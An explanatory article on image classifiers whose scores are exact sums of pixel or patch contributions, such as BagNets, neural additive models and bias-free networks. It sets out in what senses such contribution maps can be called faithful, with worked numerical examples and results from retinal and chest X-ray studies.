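# Image classifiers whose output is the sum of pixel contributions, and whether those contributions are faithful

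## What it means for contributions to add up, and to be faithful

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes a class score, or logit, for each class it can recognise, such as "cat" or "dog". A final step converts the scores into probabilities. A modern neural network computes each score through millions of arithmetic operations, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which part of the image mattered. Some researchers therefore design networks in which every class score is exactly a sum of contributions, one from each pixel or small patch of the image. Displayed as an image, these contributions form a contribution map, which the designers offer as the model's own explanation of its output. They usually call this explanation faithful, but the word has several meanings in this literature, and a map can be faithful in one sense and not in another.

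### A linear classifier on three pixels

The simplest classifier with this additive property is linear. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, where 0 is black, and the classifier multiplies them by the weights 5, 2 and −3. The products, 1.0, 1.8 and −1.5, are the pixels' contributions, and their sum, 1.3, is the score for "cat". Deleting the second pixel by setting it to zero lowers the score to −0.5, a drop of exactly its contribution, 1.8. Deleting only the third pixel raises the score by 1.5, because its contribution is negative, and deleting only the first two lowers it by 2.8, the sum of their contributions.

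A pixel with a larger weight does not necessarily contribute more to the score. The first pixel has the largest weight, so a small change to it moves the score most, but the second pixel contributes more to this particular score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that return 1.05 and 10 times the money put in. If 100,000 dollars goes into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second only 10,000.

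Zero is only one possible baseline, the content that replaces a deleted part of the image. The resulting change in the class score is the deletion effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros, the average over the data and a blurred copy of the image among the common baselines. With mid-grey (0.5) as the baseline, deleting the second pixel lowers the score by only 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. To match the deletion effect, a pixel's contribution must be redefined as its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline. The contributions then add up to the image's score minus the baseline image's score, which is the usual definition of completeness. They add up to the image's score itself only when the baseline image scores zero. Many classifiers also add a constant, the bias, which belongs to no pixel. In a linear example, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations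 for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) divides the bias equally among the pixels.

In a deep network, these facts no longer all hold. Suppose the score is ten times the brightest pixel, an operation close to the max-pooling layers of many image networks. The same image now scores 9. One can still write the score as a weighted sum, with weights 0, 10 and 0 and contributions 0, 9 and 0, but the weights now depend on the image. Deleting the second pixel lowers the score by 4, not 9, because the third pixel becomes the brightest. Deleting the third pixel alone has no effect, but deleting both the second and third lowers the score by 7. If the third pixel brightened to 1.0, the second pixel's contribution would drop from 9 to 0 even though the second pixel had not changed.

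The mismatch is general. Ancona and colleagues examined four gradient-based methods and one that deletes features one at a time, and proved that the methods' contributions match the deletion effects of every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. If deleting any set of pixels lowered the score by the sum of their contributions, the score of every partly deleted image would be a sum over the remaining pixels, as in a linear model. One number per pixel cannot represent an interaction, which is an effect that pixels have only together. In the paper's experiments, a shallow network that classified film reviews behaved almost linearly. All five methods agreed for this network, and their contributions tracked deletion effects for almost every number of deleted words.

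### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

A contribution map for a deep network can be post-hoc or built in. A post-hoc map comes from a separate method applied to a network that was not designed to provide one. The model's own forward computation defines a built-in map. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) makes the same distinction, and its examples of models with built-in explanations include BagNets, which add up the votes of small patches, and B-cos networks, whose weights are trained to resemble the input.

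Post-hoc methods are attractive because they work on any trained network and leave its accuracy unchanged, as Böhle (2024) describes in *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. But nobody knows the true reasons for the network's output, so nobody can check a method's map against them. Different methods also give different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Böhle and co-workers arranged inputs so that certain regions could not affect the output, and some popular methods still gave those regions importance.

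*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to training. The usual objective rewards correct predictions but not sensible responses to inputs with pieces missing, and methods that delete pieces rely on such responses. The paper is about language models, but the same reasoning applies to image networks, whose training images seldom contain grey squares. If the explanation depends on properties that ordinary training does not produce, the remedy is to design the model to have them.

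Designing a model to be interpretable does not prove that its explanations are faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) report the case for inherently interpretable models but warn that inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise". Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a network weights some parts of its input more than others. Researchers first treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that view. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold built-in explanations to the same tests as post-hoc ones.

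### Four senses of "faithful"

Those tests need a definition of what they test. Four are in use, and the brightest-pixel classifier separates them.

| Sense | Requirement | Kind of statement | Brightest-pixel classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | The contributions add up to the class score with nothing left over | Arithmetic | Holds |
| Separate contribution | Each contribution depends on its own pixel or patch alone | A fact about the network's wiring | Fails |
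| Deletion effects | A contribution predicts the change in score when a baseline replaces its part | A claim about behaviour | Fails |
| Computation | The map reflects the steps by which the network arrived at the score | A claim about mechanism | Fails: the comparison between pixels is missing |

An exact sum is easy to get. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) remark in *Keeping Parts Honest* that the exactness of their own model's sum "would hold for any linear head", that is, for any network whose last layer adds up weighted features. If each feature sits at a position in the image, the weighted features are contributions that sum to the score, even when every feature contains information from the whole image. An exact sum also doesn't determine the contributions, even for a linear classifier. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which the score is divided among the pixels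 in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. For the three-pixel image this gives about 0.30, 0.54 and 0.45, which again add up to 1.3, but the third pixel now appears as evidence for "cat" although deleting it raises the score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, in a linear model, completeness and two other common requirements together leave weight times value as the only answer.

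One can also prove that contributions are separate without data, by checking which pixels can affect each term. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, call models that add up terms from separate groups of features faithful by construction. But their definition allows each term to be multiplied by a coefficient computed from the whole image, so a contribution can depend on pixels outside its group even when its term does not. If the architecture doesn't guarantee separation, one can measure how much the contributions depend on other pixels. Tomczyk and colleagues took five classifiers that explain a bird's species by the evidence from its parts, such as the head or a wing, and erased everything except one part. This changed between 8 and 52% of the evidence credited to the parts. When they erased the part itself and kept the rest, 62 to 108% of its evidence remained. Their own model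 processes each part alone and adds separate terms for pairs of parts, so erasing everything else changes none of the evidence credited to a part.

If the score is an exact sum of terms that each depend on one patch, deleting a patch changes only that patch's term. The deletion effect is therefore the patch's contribution minus whatever the baseline contributes in its place. The baseline's contribution need not be small. In the model of Tomczyk and colleagues, a part kept about 6% of its evidence when replaced by mean colour and about 19% when replaced by a blurred copy. The rank correlation between the contributions and the measured effects of removing parts was still 0.94, against at most 0.34 for the competing models. Much of this agreement is tied to keeping the parts separate, since encoding them in isolation, with no other change to the network, raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85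 in an ablation.

Without separation, experiments are needed to find out whether contributions predict the effects of deletion. Madsen and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance. They also require the intervention to be of a kind the model was trained on, because otherwise the measured effect may only show how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs. *FaCT* (2025) presents a model that splits class scores exactly into contributions from concepts, which are learned patterns that recur across images. The paper still tests these contributions by deleting the highest-ranked concepts and measuring how far the score drops.

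*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for such caution. It studies methods that satisfy completeness and that, in a model without interactions, treat each feature on its own. These include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the best-known post-hoc methods. The paper proves that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, nobody can rely on such attributions to do better than random guessing about how the output responds when a feature changes near the given input. For example, the output can be sensitive to a feature whose attribution is zero. The theorem covers general-purpose methods and small changes, so the built-in map of a particular architecture might still predict the effect of deletions well, but the exact sum is not a reason to expect that it will.

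The computation sense is the most demanding and the closest to ordinary usage. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and they distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heatmap can be faithful in this sense only under the assumption, which they state but do not endorse, that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the reasoning process is not observable, so researchers check faithfulness indirectly, using proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. One proxy is the randomisation test, which replaces trained weights with random ones to see whether the map changes.

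Böhle's argument for calling built-in maps faithful falls between the exact-sum and computation senses of the word. For each image, his networks reduce to a single linear map that equals the full model computation, and he counts the map as faithful for that reason. The equality holds, and post-hoc methods usually offer less. But the weights 0, 10 and 0 summarize the brightest-pixel classifier just as exactly, and they omit how the classifier computes those weights, which is all it does. Madsen and colleagues claim less for their own models, writing that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency".

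Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. That suits deletion effects and the computation sense, where a map can be more or less accurate, but it doesn't suit exact sums or separate contributions, which are either present or absent.

### Class scores and probabilities

In all of these sums, the contributions add up to the class score, not the probability. A sigmoid, which converts a single score into a probability, turns the linear classifier's score of 1.3 into 0.79. Deleting each of the three pixels alone changes the probability by −0.21, −0.41 and +0.16, which sum to −0.46. Deleting all three together lowers it by only 0.29, to 0.5.

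Softmax, the usual choice for several classes, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If "dog" scores 0.3 on the same image, the probability of "cat" is 0.73. If we then add five times the first pixel to both scores, the probabilities stay the same for every image, but the first pixel's contribution to "cat" doubles from 1.0 to 2.0. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this in an image network by adding the same amount, taken from one corner of a late layer, to every class score. The probabilities did not change, but the heatmaps for the class scores became badly distorted.

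Researchers disagree about whether to explain the class score or the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) observes that the standard training loss applies softmax before comparing the output with the labels, which is a reason to treat the probability as the intended output. The advantage of the class score is that pixel contributions add up to it. One way to connect the two is to explain the difference between two classes. Subtracting the contributions to "dog" from those to "cat" cancels any amount common to both scores. The resulting differences still add up exactly to the gap between the two scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Tomczyk and colleagues report their explanations in a similar form, as each part's contribution to the predicted class minus its average contribution to the next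 three classes.

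## Adding up the votes of separate image patches

Some networks score each patch of an image for every class without access to the rest of the image, and then average the patch scores as a last step to get the class score. This guarantees that each patch's contribution depends only on that patch and that the contributions add up exactly to the class score. The best-known networks of this kind are the BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*.

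BagNets are named after the bag-of-features classifiers that were common before deep learning. Those classifiers counted how often each entry in a vocabulary of small visual patterns occurred in an image but ignored its position. If a linear classifier turns the counts into a class score, each occurrence adds a fixed amount, whatever else the image contains. BagNets keep this property but use a deep network in place of the vocabulary.

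### How a BagNet computes a class score

A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard network made mostly of convolutions. A convolution computes each output value from a small window of the layer below, often 3 × 3 positions. Each layer with such a window widens the receptive field, the region of the image that can influence a given unit. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the 3 × 3 windows with 1 × 1 windows, which do not widen the receptive field. As a result, a unit in the last layer sees a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, in an image 224 pixels wide. Brendel explains in the code's documentation, *bag of local features models*, that running the network on the whole image is equivalent to splitting it into patches.

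The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, or features. For every class, a linear classifier multiplies the features by fixed weights and adds up the products, which gives the patch's score for that class. The average of these scores is the class score, so a patch's contribution is its own score divided by the number of patches. One can equally well average the features first and apply the weights afterwards, because both operations are sums:

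Σ_d w_d · (1/n) Σ_i F_id = (1/n) Σ_i (Σ_d w_d · F_id)

Here F_id is feature d of patch i, w_d is the weight of that feature for the class, and n is the number of patches. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, use this identity to obtain all the patch scores in one pass through the network. If a nonlinear layer followed the averaging, the identity would no longer hold, and the patches would not have separate contributions.

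Small patches cost accuracy. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct if its true class gets the highest score, and top-5 accuracy if the true class is among the five highest. Brendel and Bethge reported a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the level of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. With 33-pixel patches they reached 87.6%. The group behind berenslab's *BagNets v2* later retrained all three versions, with these results:

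| Patch width | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 46.14% | 70.40% |
| 17 pixels | 58.26% | 80.79% |
| 33 pixels | 65.48% | 86.34% |

For comparison, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) lists a top-1 accuracy of 76.12% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 81.43% for ViT-B/16, a transformer network. BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50, at about 155 images per second against 570, because their layers shrink the image less. The original BagNet weights are sensitive to numerical precision. In berenslab's tests, the top-1 accuracy of the original 33-pixel network fell from 66.70% in 32-bit arithmetic to 57.96% when part of the computation used 16 bits. Changing the precision also changes the patch scores, though they still average to the class score.

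### An example with four patches

Suppose a network divides an image into four non-overlapping patches and scores them 5, 1, −2 and 0 for "cat". The class score is the average, 1, so the patches contribute 1.25, 0.25, −0.5 and 0. If the other three patches came from a different photograph, the first would still contribute 1.25.

If the network scores a blank patch at 0.4, replacing the first patch with a blank changes the class score to (0.4 + 1 − 2 + 0) / 4 = −0.15. This is a drop of 1.15, which is the patch's contribution of 1.25 minus the blank's 0.1. Deleting the fourth patch in the same way raises the score by 0.1, although that patch contributes nothing. Deleting the first and third together lowers the score by 0.55, the sum of their separate drops of 1.15 and −0.6. Every blank contributes the same 0.1, so ranking the patches by contribution gives the same order as ranking them by how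 much their deletion lowers the score. The two orders might differ if blurred copies replaced the patches, because each blurred patch can get a different score.

In a real BagNet the patches overlap, so the guarantee is a little weaker. Brendel and Bethge state that the effects of changes to the image on the class score add up exactly when the changes are more than one patch width apart. Two closer changes can fall within the same patch and interact there. Deleting a square of the image also alters patches that lie only partly inside it, which may be why Hesse and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.797, rather than 1, between contributions and deletion effects for BagNet-33.

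Accuracy depends more on which patches vote for a class than on how strongly they vote. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score above a threshold with one and every score below it with zero. At the best thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within three to four percentage points of the original.

### What the patch scores leave open

Within a patch, a BagNet is an ordinary deep network. A colour patch 33 pixels wide has 3,267 input values, and we can't tell from its score how the network combined them. Brendel and Bethge looked for clues in the highest-scoring patches for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, since anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The network recognised book jackets mainly by their text and confused them with other things that carry text, such as T-shirts. It misclassified a photograph of a cleaver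 as a Granny Smith apple because of some green pieces of cucumber. Such findings help track down errors, but they depend on a person's interpretation of the patches. We know from the sum that the patch with the fingers raised the score for "tench", but it would take further experiments to find out whether the fingers or the green background was responsible.

The sum also does not determine which pixels were responsible for the result. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a BagNet for retinal images in which neighbouring 33-pixel patches start 8 pixels apart, so a typical pixel belongs to about 17 patches. A spot a few pixels wide can raise the scores of all 17, and the map then shows a blob much larger than the spot. Dividing each patch's contribution equally among its pixels would keep the sum exact, but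 the network does not use that convention. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) rates BagNet's explanations as faithful but notes that they lack pixel-level attributions.

Relations between distant parts cannot affect the score. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because a BagNet ignores whether there is a frame or a saddle. More training would not help. Suppose a class requires two distant marks to have the same colour, and a red mark adds r to the class score while a blue mark adds b. Two red marks add 2r, two blue marks add 2b, and one of each adds r + b, which is halfway between, so the mismatched image can never score lower than both matching ones. The same limit applies to the difference between two class scores, which is also a sum of separate patch terms.

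How much a classifier loses in this way depends on the task, and for ImageNet in 2019 the loss was surprisingly small. Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks use relations between distant parts of an image by masking squares one at a time and then all together. If distant parts do not interact, the separate effects should add up to the joint effect. For VGG-16, an older standard network, the effects nearly added up once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images that a texture algorithm had scrambled so much that people struggled to recognise them. The paper concludes that local patterns are enough for much of ImageNet, so training on it does little to make networks learn anything else.

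### One network per feature

The smallest possible patch is a single feature. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, built models of this kind for tables of data, such as patients' ages and laboratory results. Each feature has its own small network, and the score is

β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

where x_k is the value of feature k, f_k(x_k) is the output of its network and β is a constant. Training fits all the networks together.

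You et al. place neural additive models in the same family as BagNets, since in both each term comes from its own subset of the input. But in a neural additive model each f_k depends on only one number, so one can plot it as a curve, and the K curves together describe the whole model exactly. Agarwal and colleagues also shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and adjust β to match. A contribution of zero then means that this value of the feature moves the score neither up nor down from the average. Zero has no such meaning in a BagNet. In the four-patch example, the patch with a contribution of zero still lowered the score compared with a blank.

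How much accuracy the additive model loses again depends on how much the features matter in combination. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the paper reports an AUC of 0.830 for the additive model, 0.832 for an unrestricted neural network and 0.791 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) For house prices in California, the additive model's typical error was 0.562, better than linear regression at 0.728 but worse than the unrestricted network at 0.492. A likely reason is that the price depends on longitude and latitude jointly, for example on whether a house is in a particular city, and adding a separate curve for each coordinate cannot represent this.

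The brightness of one pixel on its own gives almost no information about what a photograph shows, so a model with one term per pixel would be of little use. If the patch is as large as the image, the model is an ordinary classifier with a single contribution, equal to the class score. Patch size determines where a model falls between these extremes, unless the model learns which patches to group, as the one by You and colleagues does.

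### Retinal scans and chest X-rays

Patch voting suits tasks in which the evidence is small and local, including many in medical imaging. Diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, first appears as tiny lesions scattered over the retina. In 2023, Djoumessi and colleagues trained a 33-pixel BagNet to detect cases of at least moderate severity. The standard BagNet gave cluttered maps, in which many patches of healthy tissue contributed to the score, so they added a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all patch scores and pushes most scores towards zero. They call the result a sparse BagNet.

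The penalty made the maps much cleaner but classification slightly worse. Accuracy was 0.928, compared with 0.936 for the BagNet without the penalty and 0.942 for ResNet-50. The model detected 75% of diseased eyes, compared with 78% and 81% for the other two. On 15 images in which an ophthalmologist had marked the lesions, the share of positively scored patches that contained a marked lesion rose from 22% to 79%. When she re-examined the few apparent false alarms, she judged that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed.

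When grading the disease on a five-step scale, the sparse BagNet recognised none of the severe cases and classified nearly all of them as moderate. The paper attributes this to the larger lesions of the later stages, which the design does not suit. But the BagNet without the penalty uses patches of the same size and graded 52% of the severe cases correctly, so the penalty must be a large part of the cause. The penalty therefore changed how the model classifies images, as well as making its map cleaner.

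In a 2025 study, Djoumessi and colleagues gave a sparse BagNet the harder task of detecting retinopathy from its mildest stage. On the internal test images, its accuracy was 0.906 and its AUC 0.904, compared with 0.914 and 0.935 for ResNet-50. On ten datasets from other sources, its AUC was higher than ResNet-50's on four and lower on six. The researchers then tested whether the explanations help clinicians. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, judged 60 retinal images in each of three conditions: alone, with the model's prediction and confidence, and with both of these plus up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence for disease. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on 75% of them.

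| Support | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, mild disease | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 0.483 | 15.2 |
| Prediction and confidence | 0.758 | 0.617 | 15.9 |
| Prediction, confidence and boxes | 0.786 | 0.733 | 11.7 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The boxes added little overall, and even for mild disease the gain they added was not statistically significant. They did clearly reduce the time per image, by about a quarter. When the model was wrong, its support had no detectable effect on the doctors' accuracy.

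These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they may seem. The doctors never saw boxes from a post-hoc method, so the study cannot show whether exact contributions helped them more than any well-placed box would. They also saw only the largest positive terms of the sum. In the 2023 model, most of the non-zero votes in diseased eyes were for "healthy", and 12 boxes around suspicious spots would omit all of them.

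*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chest X-rays, much as in the four-patch example. It cuts each image into 64 non-overlapping patches, each 64 pixels wide, runs the same standard network on every patch and averages the scores. Across the dataset's 14 labels, the mean AUC was 0.902, against 0.911 for the same network applied to whole images. Larger patches changed the mean little, although they helped noticeably with pneumonia. In one image that the model wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung, the map traced a chest tube, because the model had learned to recognise this treatment for the condition.

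The paper describes what such maps miss. Lung congestion, for example, often shows as an enlarged heart together with changes in both lungs, and no single patch contains all of these. A bias that affects the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one manufacturer's machines, spreads evenly over the map and is hard to notice.

Two of the paper's refinements also lose part of the guarantee. The first multiplies every patch score by the predicted probability of the class to add some context. In the four-patch example, the class score is 1, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.73, so the first patch's score of 5 becomes about 3.7. If the other patches changed and the probability fell to 0.2, the same patch's score would become 1. The second refinement smooths the blocky map by shifting the image many times and averaging the maps. Each shift divides the image into different patches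 and can change the class score, so the smoothed map no longer adds up to the model's score for the original image.

Other variants add abilities that patch voting lacks, but their patches no longer contribute independently. *This actually looks like that* (2024) introduces Proto-BagNets, which compare 33-pixel patches of retinal scans with a few learned example patches, so that a user can see what kinds of patch the network responds to. The network scores each example by its five best matches in the image, so whether a patch counts depends on how well the others match. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds attention to a BagNet to capture relations across the retina. The evidence at each location can then depend on other locations, so the map no longer shows what a patch would contribute by itself.

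*SAP-ViT* (2026) is a transformer for medical images that splits each class score into one term per patch. It computes these terms from last-layer features, which already contain information from the other patches. The sum is exact over those features, but the paper describes mapping them back to the image as approximate.

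## Writing a whole network as one weighted sum of its pixels

A patch-voting network can write its class scores as an exact sum because it processes each patch separately. Most image networks mix information from across the whole image, but we can also write their class scores as sums over pixels. In many of these networks, the only nonlinear steps are simple switches, and the rest is linear once we know how the switches are set for a given image. The most common switch is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero.

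### One unit and its bias

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2a − b + 1), where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. If both equal 1, the pixels contribute 2 and −1, the bias contributes 1, and the output is 2. As long as the expression in brackets is positive, the unit is exactly the linear function 2a − b + 1. If a = 0 and b = 2, the expression is −1, so the unit outputs 0 and neither the pixels nor the bias contribute anything.

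For a network with one hidden layer of such units, the class score is

vᵀ D(x) (U x + c) + d = [vᵀ D(x) U] x + [vᵀ D(x) c + d]

Here x is the list of pixel values, U and c are the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and v and d are those of the output. D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on for this image and a 0 for every unit that is off. The first bracket on the right is an input-dependent linear map, W(x), and the second is a bias term, b(x). More layers add more factors to the products but do not change the form, so for any ReLU network

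score = W(x) x + b(x)

Suppose a second unit computes ReLU(b − 3a + 1), and the score is three times the first unit plus five times the second, minus 1. At a = b = 1, the second unit is off and the score is 5. Pixels a and b contribute 6 and −3, and b(x) is 2. If a falls to 0.5, the second unit switches on and the score becomes 4.5. The pixels now contribute −4.5 and 2, and b(x) is 7. The network's stored biases are the same in both cases, but their total effect depends on which units are on.

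Other common layers fit the same form. Convolutions and averages are linear, and max-pooling is another kind of switch, which passes on the largest of several values. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales values using averages collected during training, so after training it multiplies each value by a constant and adds another.

W(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, so standard software can compute it in a single backward pass, without multiplying out the matrices. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient gives the contributions, so researchers call this map input times gradient. Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same map in a ReLU network, although that method passes the score back layer by layer using its own rule.

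### Reporting the bias or averaging the gradient

Input times gradient leaves out b(x), which can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, observed that the constants hidden in batch normalisation are often much larger than the explicit biases. Their solution is to give the biases contributions of their own. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so its contribution is its value times the gradient of the score with respect to it:

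score = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂b_k

Here f is the class score as a function of the pixels x_i and the biases b_k. In the two-unit example at a = b = 1, the biases of the two units contribute 3 and 0, and the output bias contributes −1. These add up to the missing 2. The paper calls the pixel gradients and the bias contributions together the full gradient.

A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position, so its bias contributions also form an image. Srinivas and Fleuret combine all these images into a single map, called FullGrad, by taking their absolute values, rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1, enlarging them to the size of the input and adding them up. The result no longer sums to the score. It also leaves out the biases in fully connected layers, which have no position, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also points out this departure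 from completeness. Keeping the signs instead of taking absolute values worked better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, but worse on Srinivas and Fleuret's two main deletion tests.

Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that a map cannot, in general, have two desirable properties at once. The first is that the map stays the same as long as the network computes the same linear function, and the second is that the score can be recovered from the map and the image. A linear function of D pixels has D weights and a bias, but a map has only D numbers. Some different functions must therefore share a map, which cannot give the right score for each of them. Without biases, the D weights are enough to recover the score, so a map can have both properties.

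Integrated gradients, a method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gives up the first requirement. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line)

The contributions from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so input times gradient is 0 for the pixel, and the full gradient assigns the whole output to a bias. Along the line from a baseline of 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and integrated gradients assigns the pixel 0.5 × 2 = 1. Both methods account for the whole output, but the full gradient describes the function near x =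 2, while integrated gradients describes it along the whole path from the baseline.

The second account can also give odd results. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which the score equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are larger. At (4, 4), integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives contributions of 10 and 6, but at (1.5, 1.5) it gives 2.5 and 3.5. The second input appears more important at (1.5, 1.5), although the score is three times as sensitive to the first at both points, because most of the line from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) lies where the other formula applies.

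Supporters of integrated gradients often cite the axioms it satisfies, such as completeness and the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same contributions. Sarpong and Commey note that several different sets of axioms single out integrated gradients along the straight line, but only once the class of methods and the path have been fixed. The axioms therefore do not show that a straight line from a blank image is the right comparison.

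### Networks without biases

One can also build the network without biases, so that b(x) is zero for every image. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) does this for several standard architectures and calls the results X-DNNs. In such a network, the input-times-gradient contributions sum exactly to the output and equal integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

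Both facts follow from the way the network scales. For any α ≥ 0, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z). Multiplication by a weight matrix scales in the same way, and so does max-pooling, because the largest value is still the largest after scaling. Without biases, the whole network therefore satisfies

f(αx) = α f(x)

Without biases, halving all the pixel values halves every class score. The unit ReLU(2a − b + 1) has a bias of 1, so halving both pixels from 1 to 0.5 lowers its output from 2 to 1.5, not to 1.

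Now differentiate both sides with respect to α. The right side gives f(x). By the chain rule, the left side gives the sum of each pixel times its gradient, evaluated at αx. Setting α = 1 yields

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x)

which is the exact sum. As for integrated gradients, the points on the line from the zero image to x are scaled copies of x. Scaling by a positive factor never changes the sign of a value inside the network, so every switch keeps its setting and the gradient is the same all along the line. Its average is then simply the gradient at x, and IG_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

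Integrated gradients normally takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per image, but here it takes only one. Hesse and colleagues wanted this speed because they use contribution maps during training, for example to penalise a network for relying on unwanted features. They estimate that training a ResNet-50 this way takes about 130 times less computing time than training it with a sampled variant of integrated gradients that uses 32 reference images.

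The loss of accuracy on ImageNet was small:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference from integrated gradients, with biases | Difference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The last two columns give the average relative difference, per pixel, between input times gradient and integrated gradients. The two maps differ greatly in ordinary networks but agree in the bias-free networks, apart from numerical error in approximating integrated gradients.

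The loss in top-1 accuracy is larger. In their 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues list 75.81% for a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation and 73.51% for one that also has no biases. They had expected a greater loss, since earlier work held that biases matter for performance. They suggest that the network learns some form of averaging within its layers that makes up for the missing biases, but they did not test this.

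Removing the biases also has side effects. An all-zero image scores zero for every class, so the network gives all classes the same probability. Pixels with values near zero tend to get small contributions even when they matter. Software usually subtracts the average colour from images before the network receives them, so these pixels are the ones close to that average, not the black ones. On the other hand, changing the contrast doesn't affect which class a bias-free network predicts. When the researchers multiplied the images by smaller and smaller factors, the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while the bias-free version's stayed the same because all its class scores shrank in proportion.

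A network whose output scales in proportion to its input need not be linear, and its pixel contributions need not match the effects of deleting those pixels. The brightest-pixel classifier, for example, has no bias, and doubling the image doubles its score. Input times gradient and integrated gradients from a zero baseline both give the contributions of 0, 9 and 0 that did not match its deletion effects.

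### Exact sums for ordinary language models

Many newer networks, especially transformers, use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, and attention and normalisation layers that do not scale with their input. Their ordinary gradient therefore does not give an exact sum. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, obtained an exact sum for three families of publicly available language models, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, without retraining them or changing what they compute. Arcadia Science (2025) places this work in a line of research that began with small bias-free ReLU networks and moved on to networks that generate images.

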